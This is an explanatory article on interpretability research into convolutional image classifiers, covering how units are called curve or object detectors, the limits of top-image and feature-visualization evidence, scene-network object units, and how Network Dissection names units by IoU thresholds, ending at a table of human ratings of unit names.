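# Curve detectors and object detectors in convolutional vision networks

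## What a unit in a convolutional network is, and what it means to say it detects something

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each made up of small filters. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting the numbers in the filters until the network's output mostly matches the labels. Nobody decides what any single filter should respond to. Between 2014 and 2021, several research groups looked inside such networks and reported filters that respond to things people have words for, such as lamps, dogs and curves. They called these filters detectors. The word covers claims of quite different strength, and the evidence for them ranges from a handful of striking pictures to long series of measurements.

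### From an image to an activation map

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network typical of the period. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A filter in its first layer is a grid of 7 by 7 weights for each of the three colour channels, or 147 weights in all. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. If the weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives a large sum, and a uniform patch gives a sum near zero. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

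The rectified linear function, or ReLU, then sets every negative sum to zero, so a zero can come from either a blank patch or the exact reverse of the pattern. The result is the filter's activation map, a grid of values that shows where in the image the pattern occurs and how strongly. Pooling shrinks the map to 55 by 55 by keeping only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block, which makes the exact position of the pattern matter less.

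Here, a unit is one filter applied at every position of the image. Many papers call it a neuron, a channel or a feature map. The first layer of this network has 96 units and so produces 96 maps. Second-layer filters take those maps as input instead of pixels, so each second-layer unit is a weighted sum of first-layer units, again followed by ReLU. After five such layers, the image has become 256 maps of 6 by 6 values. Two further layers, in which each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input, and a final step turn these maps into a probability for each possible label. To get one number for a whole photograph, researchers usually take the highest value in a unit's map, or the average.

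Depth also widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a unit's value at one position. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) calculated that the theoretical field in a network of nearly the same design grows from 19 pixels across after the first layer to 195 after the fifth. They also measured the field by covering small patches of an image one at a time and recording how much the unit's activation changed, and found that it grew only from about 18 pixels to about 72. In practice, a unit in the last convolutional layer therefore depends on roughly a third of the image's width, which is enough for a lamp or a head but seldom for a whole room.

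### The networks and their training sets

Three networks come up repeatedly. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012, has five convolutional layers of 96 to 384 units each. It made the field's reputation with an error rate that Zeiler and Fergus report as 16.4% on that year's main recognition benchmark, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus's own network is a modified version of AlexNet. VGG-16, from Oxford in 2014, is deeper, with thirteen convolutional layers of small 3-by-3 filters. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is Google's network from the same year. Its layers run filters of several sizes side by side and have names such as mixed3b and mixed4a.

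The benchmark was ImageNet. Its standard training set has 1.3 million photographs, mostly of single objects, in 1,000 categories that include many breeds of dog. The version of Places that Zhou and colleagues used has 2.4 million photographs of scenes in 205 categories, such as bedroom, street and art gallery. Its labels name the scene but not the objects in it.

### Top images and feature visualization

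The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus did this with the nine strongest patches for each unit. They added a method for tracing an activation back down through the layers to show which structures in the patch had produced it. This helped with one fifth-layer unit whose nine patches appeared to have little in common. The traced images showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background, not to the objects in the foreground.

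Top images also don't show how a unit responds to the rest of the images. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) point out in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that if a filter's ten strongest images are all cats, its response to all the other cats remains unknown. The top images also depend on which collection is searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that in BERT, a language model, the sentences that most activate a given unit often share a clear pattern within one dataset, and that the pattern changes with the dataset. That result concerns text, but any search through a single collection carries the same risk. For example, a unit that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars will look like a cat unit in a collection without cars.

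Feature visualization creates an image that activates a unit, without using photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, explains the procedure using InceptionV1. The procedure starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Photographs of dogs often include lawns and leads, but an optimized image contains only what raised the activation, so it can separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it.

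Without constraints, though, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything. Researchers therefore penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps, or tie the result to a learned model of natural images. Some of what looks natural in the finished picture comes from these constraints.

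The picture also tends to show a single extreme. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, plain optimization gave something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The same article describes a second run that pushed several images to differ from one another, and some of these had no eyes. Fur texture turned out to be a better description of what the unit detects, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

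*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one known class. It compared the activations that photographs of a class and the visualization of that class's unit produced in earlier layers. By this measure, through the first two thirds of the network, photographs of a class resembled its visualization about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. The image that activates a unit most strongly may therefore do so through different computations than ordinary photographs do. The test covered only last-layer units, so it is unknown how far the problem extends to units in early layers, such as the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues also point out, independently of the experiment, that you can know where a function reaches its maximum and still know very little about its values elsewhere.

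Both kinds of picture still help people predict what will activate a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a unit of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with natural ones, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. The main experiment had ten participants, and a second with 23 had consistent results. But each pair combined a photograph that activated the unit very strongly with one that activated it very weakly, so the scores don't measure how well people predict the intermediate responses that most photographs produce.

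### Three claims in one word

A researcher who calls a unit a lamp detector may mean that its strongest responses are to lamps, that it responds to most lamps and little else, or that the network uses it to recognize lamps or the rooms that contain them. None of these claims guarantees the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Most of the photographs that strongly activate a unit can contain lamps even if the unit doesn't respond to most lamps. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs contain a lamp, and the unit counts as active when its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. If it is active on 100 photographs, 80 of which contain a lamp, it is inactive on the other 120 photographs with lamps.

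- Precision is the share of active photographs that contain the concept: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The hit rate, for which many papers say recall, is the share of photographs with the concept on which the unit is active: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of photographs without the concept on which the unit is active: 20 of 9,800, or about 0.2%.

Anyone who looks only at the photographs that activate this unit will see lamps in four out of five, and can't tell that the unit misses 120 of the 200 photographs with lamps. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but adds false alarms. If the unit is now active on 500 photographs, 160 of them with lamps, the hit rate doubles to 80% while precision drops to 32%. Lamps are so rare in this collection that even a false-alarm rate of about 3.5% produces about two false alarms for every lamp photograph detected.

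Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images measures precision alone, and only at a very high threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this perhaps the most common way of checking a label. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that it tests neither the unit's weaker responses nor whether every instance of the concept activates the unit. (Both papers call the measured quantity recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. In the terms used here it is precision.)

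Even a unit with high precision and a high hit rate may respond to something other than what its label names. In a set of photographs where dogs are the only furry things, a unit that detects fur would do well as a dog detector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, note that people who argue about such units often lack clear language for the difference between a texture detector that correlates with an object and an object detector. If the texture and the object always appear together, photographs alone may not be enough to tell which of the two a unit is.

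Whether the network uses the unit is a separate question. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position, the activity of the strongest fifth-layer unit and the probability of the correct label. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both. In a picture of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on a wheel. In a picture with people and a dog, the strongest unit responded to the faces, while the classification depended on the dog. These examples show that a unit can respond strongly to something nameable while the classification depends on something else, but three photographs are too few to show how common this is. Testing directly whether the network uses a unit requires interfering with the unit itself, for instance by ablation, which means setting its output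 to zero and measuring what the network can no longer do.

### Single units or many: the question in 2014

The terms of the debate came from neuroscience. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. The alternative is a distributed code, in which cells distinguish one object from another only as a group.

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reported the best-known case of something like a grandmother cell in an artificial network. Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The frames had no labels, and the network learned mainly by reconstructing its input. They then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of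 which showed faces, trying 20 thresholds per unit and keeping the best result. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The best units for human bodies and cat faces reached about 77% and 75%, on test sets with the same proportion of positives.

Picking the best of many units on the test images themselves inflates the result, but apparently not by much, since the best unit in an untrained copy of the network reached only 67.0% on faces. When Le and colleagues removed images with faces from the training data, the best unit fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74% of the best simple filter. So the trained unit had learned something about faces from seeing them. The researchers took the 48 images that activated it most strongly, along with an optimized image, as confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face, yet at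 its best threshold it still misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 test images. The network was also not convolutional, which matters when comparing it with later work. Its filters did not share weights across positions, so each unit belonged to one place in the image.

Two years later, Zeiler and Fergus published pictures that gave similar evidence for networks trained with labels. Second-layer units responded to corners and edges, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, some fourth-layer units to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer units to whole keyboards and dogs. All of this evidence is about the units' strongest responses.

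Agrawal, Girshick and Malik thought that such pictures made networks look as if they consisted mainly of grandmother cells, and they set a stricter test. A grandmother cell for cats should respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else, so it needs both high precision and a high hit rate. They measured both at every threshold for the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, using objects from 20 classes, cropped to keep the background from raising the scores. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had filters that came close to the standard. For most of the others, precision fell steeply even at modest hit rates.

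Agrawal and colleagues then counted how many filters it takes to recognize a class. For each class they trained a simple linear classifier on the filters' outputs, ranked the filters by the weight it gave them, and retrained it on the top one, two, three and so on. One filter was enough to reach half of the full performance on people, and two were enough for cats. Reaching 90% took 15 filters for people, 20 for cats and 100 for cows and for sofas. They put the typical figure at 30 to 40 of the layer's 256 filters, and concluded that the layer has a few grandmother-like filters but otherwise uses a distributed code. The count shows what an outside classifier can extract from the filters, but not what the network's own later layers do with them.

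Christian Szegedy and colleagues had meanwhile questioned whether single units deserved special attention, reporting that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful. Zhou and colleagues, whose paper first circulated at the end of 2014, noticed that this work and the two studies of AlexNet-type networks had all used ImageNet, and that photographs of single objects make the question hard to settle. Nobody knows in advance which parts a network should divide a face or a chair into, and the useful parts may have no names. But people can name the parts of a bedroom, such as a bed, a lamp, a cabinet and walls. If units for such objects appeared in a network trained only to label scenes, there would be much less doubt about what they detected.

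## Object detectors in a network trained only to recognize scenes

Zhou and colleagues at MIT compared two networks that shared AlexNet's architecture but were trained on different photographs. The object network, which Yangqing Jia had released with his Caffe software, was trained only on ImageNet's object categories and chose the right one 57.4% of the time. The scene network was trained only on the scene categories of Places and chose the right one 50.0% of the time. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize scenes from the object network's features, it was right only 40.8% of the time, so training on scenes had produced useful features that training on objects had not.

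Scenes make a cleaner test because people can name their parts and because those parts are loosely arranged. The eyes and nose of a face keep nearly the same positions in every photograph, but a lamp can stand on either side of a bed or on a desk in an office, so a unit that responds to lamps in any position is useful for recognizing several kinds of scene. The network could still have learned to recognize scenes without object units. Earlier programs had used textures or the overall layout of the image, and a convolutional network is flexible enough to learn either.

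In a preliminary comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of single objects and half of scenes, through both networks and took the 100 that gave each layer its highest overall activation. In the second layer, object photographs made up 55 of the object network's top 100 and 47 of the scene network's. In the last layer before the output, they made up 78 and 24. The early layers of the two networks therefore respond most strongly to similar images, and the differences appear in later layers.

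### Removing parts of the image

The researchers first looked for the parts of a photograph that the network's final answer depends on. They divided a correctly classified image into segments, removed the segment that least reduced the score for the correct scene, and repeated this until the network gave a wrong answer. The segments left at that point are roughly the minimum the network needs to recognize the scene.

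With automatically drawn segments, the remnants of bedrooms usually contained the bed, and those of art galleries the paintings. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on the SUN database, which has 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene, none of them in Places. People had outlined and labelled the objects in each photograph. The bed survived in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. A bookcase survived in 96% of the bookstores, paintings in 81% of the art galleries and a carousel in 75% of the amusement parks.

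These percentages describe the network's output, not any unit inside it. A bed also fills much of a typical bedroom photograph and has its own textures, so a network that relied on the look of bedclothes would need the bed to stay in the image too. The procedure removes one segment at a time, so it finds one remaining part of the image that is enough for the network to recognize the scene, though there may be several.

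### Measuring receptive fields

The second procedure measured the receptive fields of single units by covering small parts of images. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated it most strongly and covered part of each with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels. They moved the patch across and down the image three pixels at a time, which gave around 5,000 altered copies of each image. The positions where the patch changed the unit's response most show which part of the image the unit was responding to. Because that part lies in a different place in each image, the researchers centred each result on the unit's strongest response before averaging them.

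The average field in the last convolutional layer was almost the same size in both networks, 72 pixels across in the scene network and 70 in the object network, so field size can't explain why their units respond to different things. Fourth-layer fields were about 60 pixels across out of a possible 131, a smaller shortfall than in the last layer. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) later gave a theoretical explanation for such shortfalls. A pixel's influence decreases with distance from the centre of the field, following a bell curve, so the outer pixels have little effect.

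For the third procedure, Zhou and colleagues used the measured receptive fields to cut out the regions of each photograph that had activated the unit. Anyone judging a lamp unit would then look at the lamp and not at the rest of the room.

### Asking people to name the units

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, looked at the 60 cut-out images that activated a unit most strongly. They described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that activated the unit very weakly, and workers had to mark these as misfits before submitting.

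A unit's precision is the share of its 60 images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit only if its precision was above 75%. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, a unit that a worker labelled "legs" scored 96%, one labelled "ocean" 93% and one labelled "lamps" 84%. A "pool table" unit at 70% and a "shrubs" unit at 54% fell below the threshold.

About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Early units responded mostly to simple elements and colours, and later layers had more units for objects and scenes. The paper's central finding is that the scene network had more units for whole objects than the object network, which had more for parts of objects, even though only the object network was trained on object labels. This finding relies on workers' judgments, and the method requires a person to name what each unit detects. Network Dissection, which David Bau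 and colleagues published in 2017, automated the naming.

### Which objects have units

Zhou and colleagues then matched the workers' descriptions by hand to the object labels in SUN. By their count, 115 of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer detect no object, which leaves 141 that do. They suggest that the 115 may result from incomplete learning or may represent scenes through textures or parts, and they don't rule out that the network combines such a representation with objects. Their list of objects is broad and includes grass and road, which they class as surfaces in their own six groups.

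Fifteen units respond to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responds most strongly to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differ in the size of the figures they respond to or in what those people are doing. A unit that responds to one type of lamp will miss the others, so even a precise lamp unit should have a low hit rate for lamps in general. In the object network, fifteen units respond to dogs and several more to dogs' bodies or legs, which is less surprising because many of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds.

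Zhou and colleagues tested whether some objects have more units than others because they are more common or because they are more useful for telling scenes apart. The number of units per object has a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in SUN. To measure usefulness, the researchers used the SUN labels to calculate how well each object alone identifies each kind of scene, then counted the kinds of scene for which it was the best single clue. The number of units has a correlation of 0.84 with this count. If these are ordinary linear correlations, frequency accounts for about 29% of the variation in the number of units, and usefulness for about 71%.

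The difference matters because a network that merely summarized its training photographs would also develop units for common objects. Cushions, curtains and doors are among the 17 most common objects in SUN, but none of them is in Zhou and colleagues' chart of objects with units. Lighthouses, windmills and phone booths are in the chart, although they are not among the 50 most common. The scene labels therefore seem to have determined which objects acquired units, even though they name few of those objects. But a lighthouse nearly defines its scene, so a lighthouse unit is weaker evidence than a lamp unit that the network learned to detect an object the labels did not identify.

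The correlation of 0.84 also does not fully separate the two explanations, because an object must appear fairly often to be the best clue to anything. Usefulness here is measured from human labels rather than the network's behaviour, so an object can be an excellent clue and have several units without the network's answer depending on those units.

### How well the units find their objects

Zhou and colleagues also used the outlines in SUN for a stricter test that included a unit's weaker responses, and they reported two scores. The Jaccard index, also called IoU, is the area that the unit's active region and the object share, divided by the area they cover together. Average precision is the unit's precision averaged over the range of hit rates, from the strictest threshold to the loosest. A perfect detector would score 100% on both.

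| Object | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |

For beds, precision stays high even when the threshold is low enough to include most of them, which is close to what people would expect of something called a bed detector. For fireplaces, more than three quarters of the detections are wrong on average across thresholds. Zhou and colleagues describe the performance of many units as very high, but the bed is the only one of these eight objects with an average precision above 50%.

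Even the bed's outline is poor. If the active region were exactly as large as the bed, an IoU of 24.6% would mean that about 40% of the region lay on the bed. For the fireplace, the same calculation gives 10%. Each unit in this layer passes on a map of only 6 by 6 positions, so a sharp outline would be surprising. The billiard table has a fairly good average precision but an IoU of only 3.2%, which shows that activation can be a reasonable sign that an object is present and still be a bad guide to its extent.

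### What 60 top images can't show

The crowd workers' test is much weaker than the test on SUN, yet most of the detectors were counted using it. Its sixty images are 0.03% of a collection of 200,000 and can't be used to measure the hit rate. For this reason, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to calling a unit a detector based on its precision.

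The test also can't detect names that are too broad. A worker labelled unit 13 "lamps", but when Zhou and colleagues grouped the units by object, they listed it as a desk-lamp unit. If all the lamps among the 60 images are desk lamps, both names have the same precision, and the precision of "furniture and fittings" would be at least as high. In an experiment in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, doubling the number of images a concept covered by adding random ones did not noticeably lower this kind of score for any unit.

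Another problem is that the worker chose the theme and counted its exceptions using the same 60 images, so picking whichever theme covers the most images will raise the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends checking a name on images other than the ones that suggested it. Workers also make mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% on Mechanical Turk for concepts as clear as "lizard". Their task was different, but errors at that rate could move a unit across the 75% line in either direction.

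### Parts of objects in networks trained on objects

Zhou and colleagues had avoided the question of object parts by turning to scenes. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), a group in Edinburgh, tested whether units respond to parts that people have names for, such as wheels, heads and legs. They used photographs with outlines of 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Their main network was again an AlexNet, trained on ImageNet and then trained further to locate objects.

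The researchers treated every peak in a unit's activation map as a detection, and counted it as correct if its box overlapped the box around the real part with an IoU of at least 40%. They made detection much easier by showing the network only the objects, cropped with a little background, from photographs in its own training set. Because receptive fields are square and larger than most parts, they also moved and resized the boxes, using a correction fitted to each combination of unit and part. In the last convolutional layer, this correction raised the average precision of the best single unit, averaged over all parts, from 6.1% to 19.0%. Combining about 19 units per part, chosen by an automatic search for units that work well together, raised it to 24.2%.

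With this help, 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision above 30%, a threshold that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call generous. When they ignored false alarms and required only a hit rate above 50%, 71 parts passed. For many parts, the network has units that respond to most instances but also to many other things. Average precision varied widely between parts. One unit reached 58.2% for people's heads, and no combination improved on it. For cows' heads, the best single unit reached 24.6%, and a combination of 34 reached 41.7%. For cats' eyes, the chosen combination reached only 5.6%.

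The same study also included a test much like the one with crowd workers. For each unit, two expert annotators looked at the ten images of each kind of object that activated it most, and accepted a theme if at least seven of the ten showed it. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a unit, compared with 34 before. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say more parts passed because the test is lenient. It covers only the strongest responses, doesn't count false alarms elsewhere and doesn't require an accurate position. They suggest that this may be why researchers who looked at a few strong activations, as Zeiler and Fergus did, got the impression that units correspond to parts.

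On average, 7% of the layer's 256 units responded consistently to a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, often a colour or texture. For 78% the annotators found no theme. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60% of units that passed in Zhou and colleagues' study, because the crowd workers there judged each unit on its strongest images of any kind, whereas the annotators in Edinburgh judged it separately on cars, cows, bottles and so on. A unit for dogs' heads can't be expected to show a theme in pictures of buses. By looking at each kind of object separately, the annotators also found a unit that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They could easily have missed this if they had used a single list of top images.

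Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested which units the network's answers depend on by ablating one unit at a time and recording how far the score for the correct object fell. For a typical kind of object, only 9 of the 256 units made a clear difference. Setting those nine to zero lowered the average score, originally 69.2, by 48.6 points, while setting all the others to zero lowered it by 28.8. Of the influential units, 40% responded to a part that people can name, compared with 7% of all units. The annotators could not identify a theme for 18% of the influential units.

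Usefulness seems to matter here, as it did for scenes. The researchers blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and measured the effect on the score. Units tended to be best at detecting the parts whose removal lowered the score most (correlation 0.65). But removing larger parts also lowered the score more (correlation 0.87), and units detected larger parts better (correlation 0.7), so it is hard to separate size from usefulness. Bicycle wheels and people's heads offer some evidence that size isn't the only factor, since they take up only about a fifth of the object but units detect them with an average precision of around 60%.

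Comparing networks gives the clearest sign that the training task matters. In the same test by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, the best combinations of units averaged 18.1% over the 105 parts in an AlexNet trained on Places and 23.2% in one trained only on ImageNet's categories. Zhou and colleagues, however, had found more units for whole objects in the scene network than in the object network. A wheel unit can help a network distinguish bicycles from cows, but units for beds and buildings are more useful for distinguishing bedrooms from streets.

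## How Network Dissection names a unit

Zhou and colleagues needed crowd workers to name every unit in the scene network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could score units automatically, but only for the 105 parts they had outlines for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) extended automatic scoring to more than a thousand concepts and used the scores to name units. It treated each unit as if its task were to outline one kind of thing in photographs, and scored those outlines against existing labels. People still do most of the labelling, but they do it once, without looking at any network, so the same labels work for every unit in every network.

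### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues call their collection Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It combines five older collections and contains just over 63,000 images, labeled with 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Outlined region |
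| Part | 234 | 854 | Outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels, named by a program |

The six counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the same method, gives a total of 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

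To combine five vocabularies into one, the researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

### From activation map to name

The procedure needs no retraining of the network. For each unit in a layer, it runs as follows:

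1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Take the values at all positions of all the maps and find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% exceed. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring positions with a gradual blend of their values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
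5. Calculate the IoU between the mask and each concept in Broden.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this IoU exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit has no name.

If M(x) is the unit's mask on image x and L(x) is the region of that image labelled with the concept, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where the bars mean "number of pixels in" and each sum runs over the images. Because the sums come before the division, the result is one score for the whole dataset, and an image in which a train fills the frame counts for more than one with a train in the distance.

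Bau and colleagues calculated each score only on images with at least one label in the same category as the concept. Many images in Broden have no texture labels, for example, and if a unit responded to a striped shirt in one of them, the response would otherwise look like a false alarm.

Setting the threshold separately for each unit makes units with large and small activations comparable. In VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has maps of 14 by 14 positions, 0.5% is about one position per image on average, though most of the positions for a unit that responds to trains will be in pictures of trains. The rule also makes every unit's mask cover about the same total area, whatever the unit responds to. If grass covers 5% of the pixels, a grass unit's mask can include no more than a tenth of the grass. If a unit responds to something that covers 0.05% of the pixels, at least nine tenths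 of its mask must lie elsewhere.

Bau and colleagues summarized a layer by counting the different names its units had received, so six units named "lamp" counted once. They called this total the number of unique detectors, and used it to compare networks and to test whether single units are easier to name than random mixtures of units.

A unit receives only one name, even if several concepts pass the required score. In layer 4e of GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found a unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another, unit 759, that responds to jets and to other white, rounded objects. The project page for *Network Dissection* lists unit 759 under "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the required score, although "airplane" covers only some of what the unit responds to.

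The procedure chooses a name and scores it on the same images, as the crowd workers did. This tends to inflate the winning score, especially for a concept with only ten or twenty images. *Net2Vec* (2018), a later study of how units encode concepts, avoided this by choosing the best unit for each concept on one set of images and measuring its IoU on another.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

How hard it is to reach the 0.04 threshold depends on the size of the concept. The figures below are calculated, not measured, and assume that the unit's mask covers exactly 0.5% of the scored pixels. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper on the same method, gives this share for the dataset as a whole. The share can be higher or lower on the subset of images used for one category. For instance, a unit that responds to stripes will mark more than 0.5% of the pixels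 in the texture images.

If the mask and lamps each cover 5,000 of a million pixels and overlap on 385, together they cover 9,615 pixels. The IoU is then 385 divided by 9,615, or just over 0.04. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though only 7.7% of its mask lies on lamps and it misses 92.3% of the lamp pixels.

The same calculation for other sizes gives the minimum overlap that a unit needs:

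| Share of pixels that the concept covers | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept | Share of the concept that the mask must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.2% | 42.3% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 4.0% |
| More than 12.5% | No unit can pass | No unit can pass |

The second column is precision and the third is the hit rate, both counted in pixels instead of images. For a concept that covers 0.05% of the pixels, a unit can pass with about 96% of its mask on other things, as long as the mask covers two fifths of the concept. For a concept that covers 10%, most of the mask must be on the concept, but it can miss nearly all of the concept's pixels.

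A unit can't be named after a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, so its IoU with a concept can't exceed 0.005 divided by the concept's share of the pixels, which is 0.04 when that share is 12.5%. Eleven colour names divide all the pixels between them, so an average colour covers 9.1%, and a unit needs about 74% of its mask on that colour to be named after it. A unit also can't be named after a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, because even a mask that included all of the concept would have an IoU below 0.04.

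A unit would seldom meet even these low requirements by chance. A mask placed without regard to lamps would have about 0.5% of its area on them, and the required 7.7% is about fifteen times that. For every size in the table, a unit needs at least eight times the chance overlap. A name from Network Dissection is reasonable evidence that the unit responds to the concept, or to something associated with it, more than to most other things, but it is poor evidence that the unit responds to little else.

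*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues say the exact value matters little for their purpose because changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks but doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its name.

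Another objection in the same critique is that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 30%. The thirty example units on the project page range from 0.058 to 0.293, and eight are below 0.1. But a low IoU can also come from a difference in size between the unit's mask and the concept's region. If trains cover 2% of the pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely on trains still can't score above 0.25. A unit with an IoU of 0.1 may therefore have many false alarms or none.

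On the SUN photographs, for example, Zhou and colleagues' wardrobe unit would have passed a threshold of 0.04 and their billiard-table unit would have failed it, although the billiard-table unit's average precision was more than three times as high.

### Why only the top 0.5%

The activation threshold affects which name a unit gets. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% for the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. Thresholds stricter than 0.5% identified fewer objects, while looser ones gave more units the names of colours, textures and large regions. For example, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both matched the colour brown best when the threshold was loose.

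Mask size is again part of the explanation. A colour that covers 9.1% of the pixels can score at most 0.055 when the mask covers 0.5%, but up to 0.44 when the mask covers 4%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) tested 100 randomly chosen units with a related naming method and also found that the categories of names shift as the threshold falls. It argues that mask size isn't enough to explain the shift, since a larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts. But a large mask also limits the scores of small concepts. If the mask covers 20% of the pixels, a concept that covers 0.5% can't score above 0.025, even if the mask includes all of it.

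Zhou and colleagues defend the strict threshold because it picks out the specific things a unit is most sensitive to. That makes sense for finding object detectors, but the name "horse" then describes only the strongest half a percent of the unit's responses. "Brown" might better describe its moderate responses.

### Do people accept the names?

Bau and colleagues had Mechanical Turk raters judge the names given to units in the AlexNet trained on Places. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the regions that activated it most strongly highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions.

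The researchers compared the automatic phrases with human-written descriptions from the earlier study. Three people had described each unit, and the researchers used the most common description or, where all three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters checked these descriptions, and a unit counted as interpretable only if they confirmed its description. A second group then judged the human descriptions of those units again. The researchers mixed automatic and human phrases at random and didn't tell the raters which were which.

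| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

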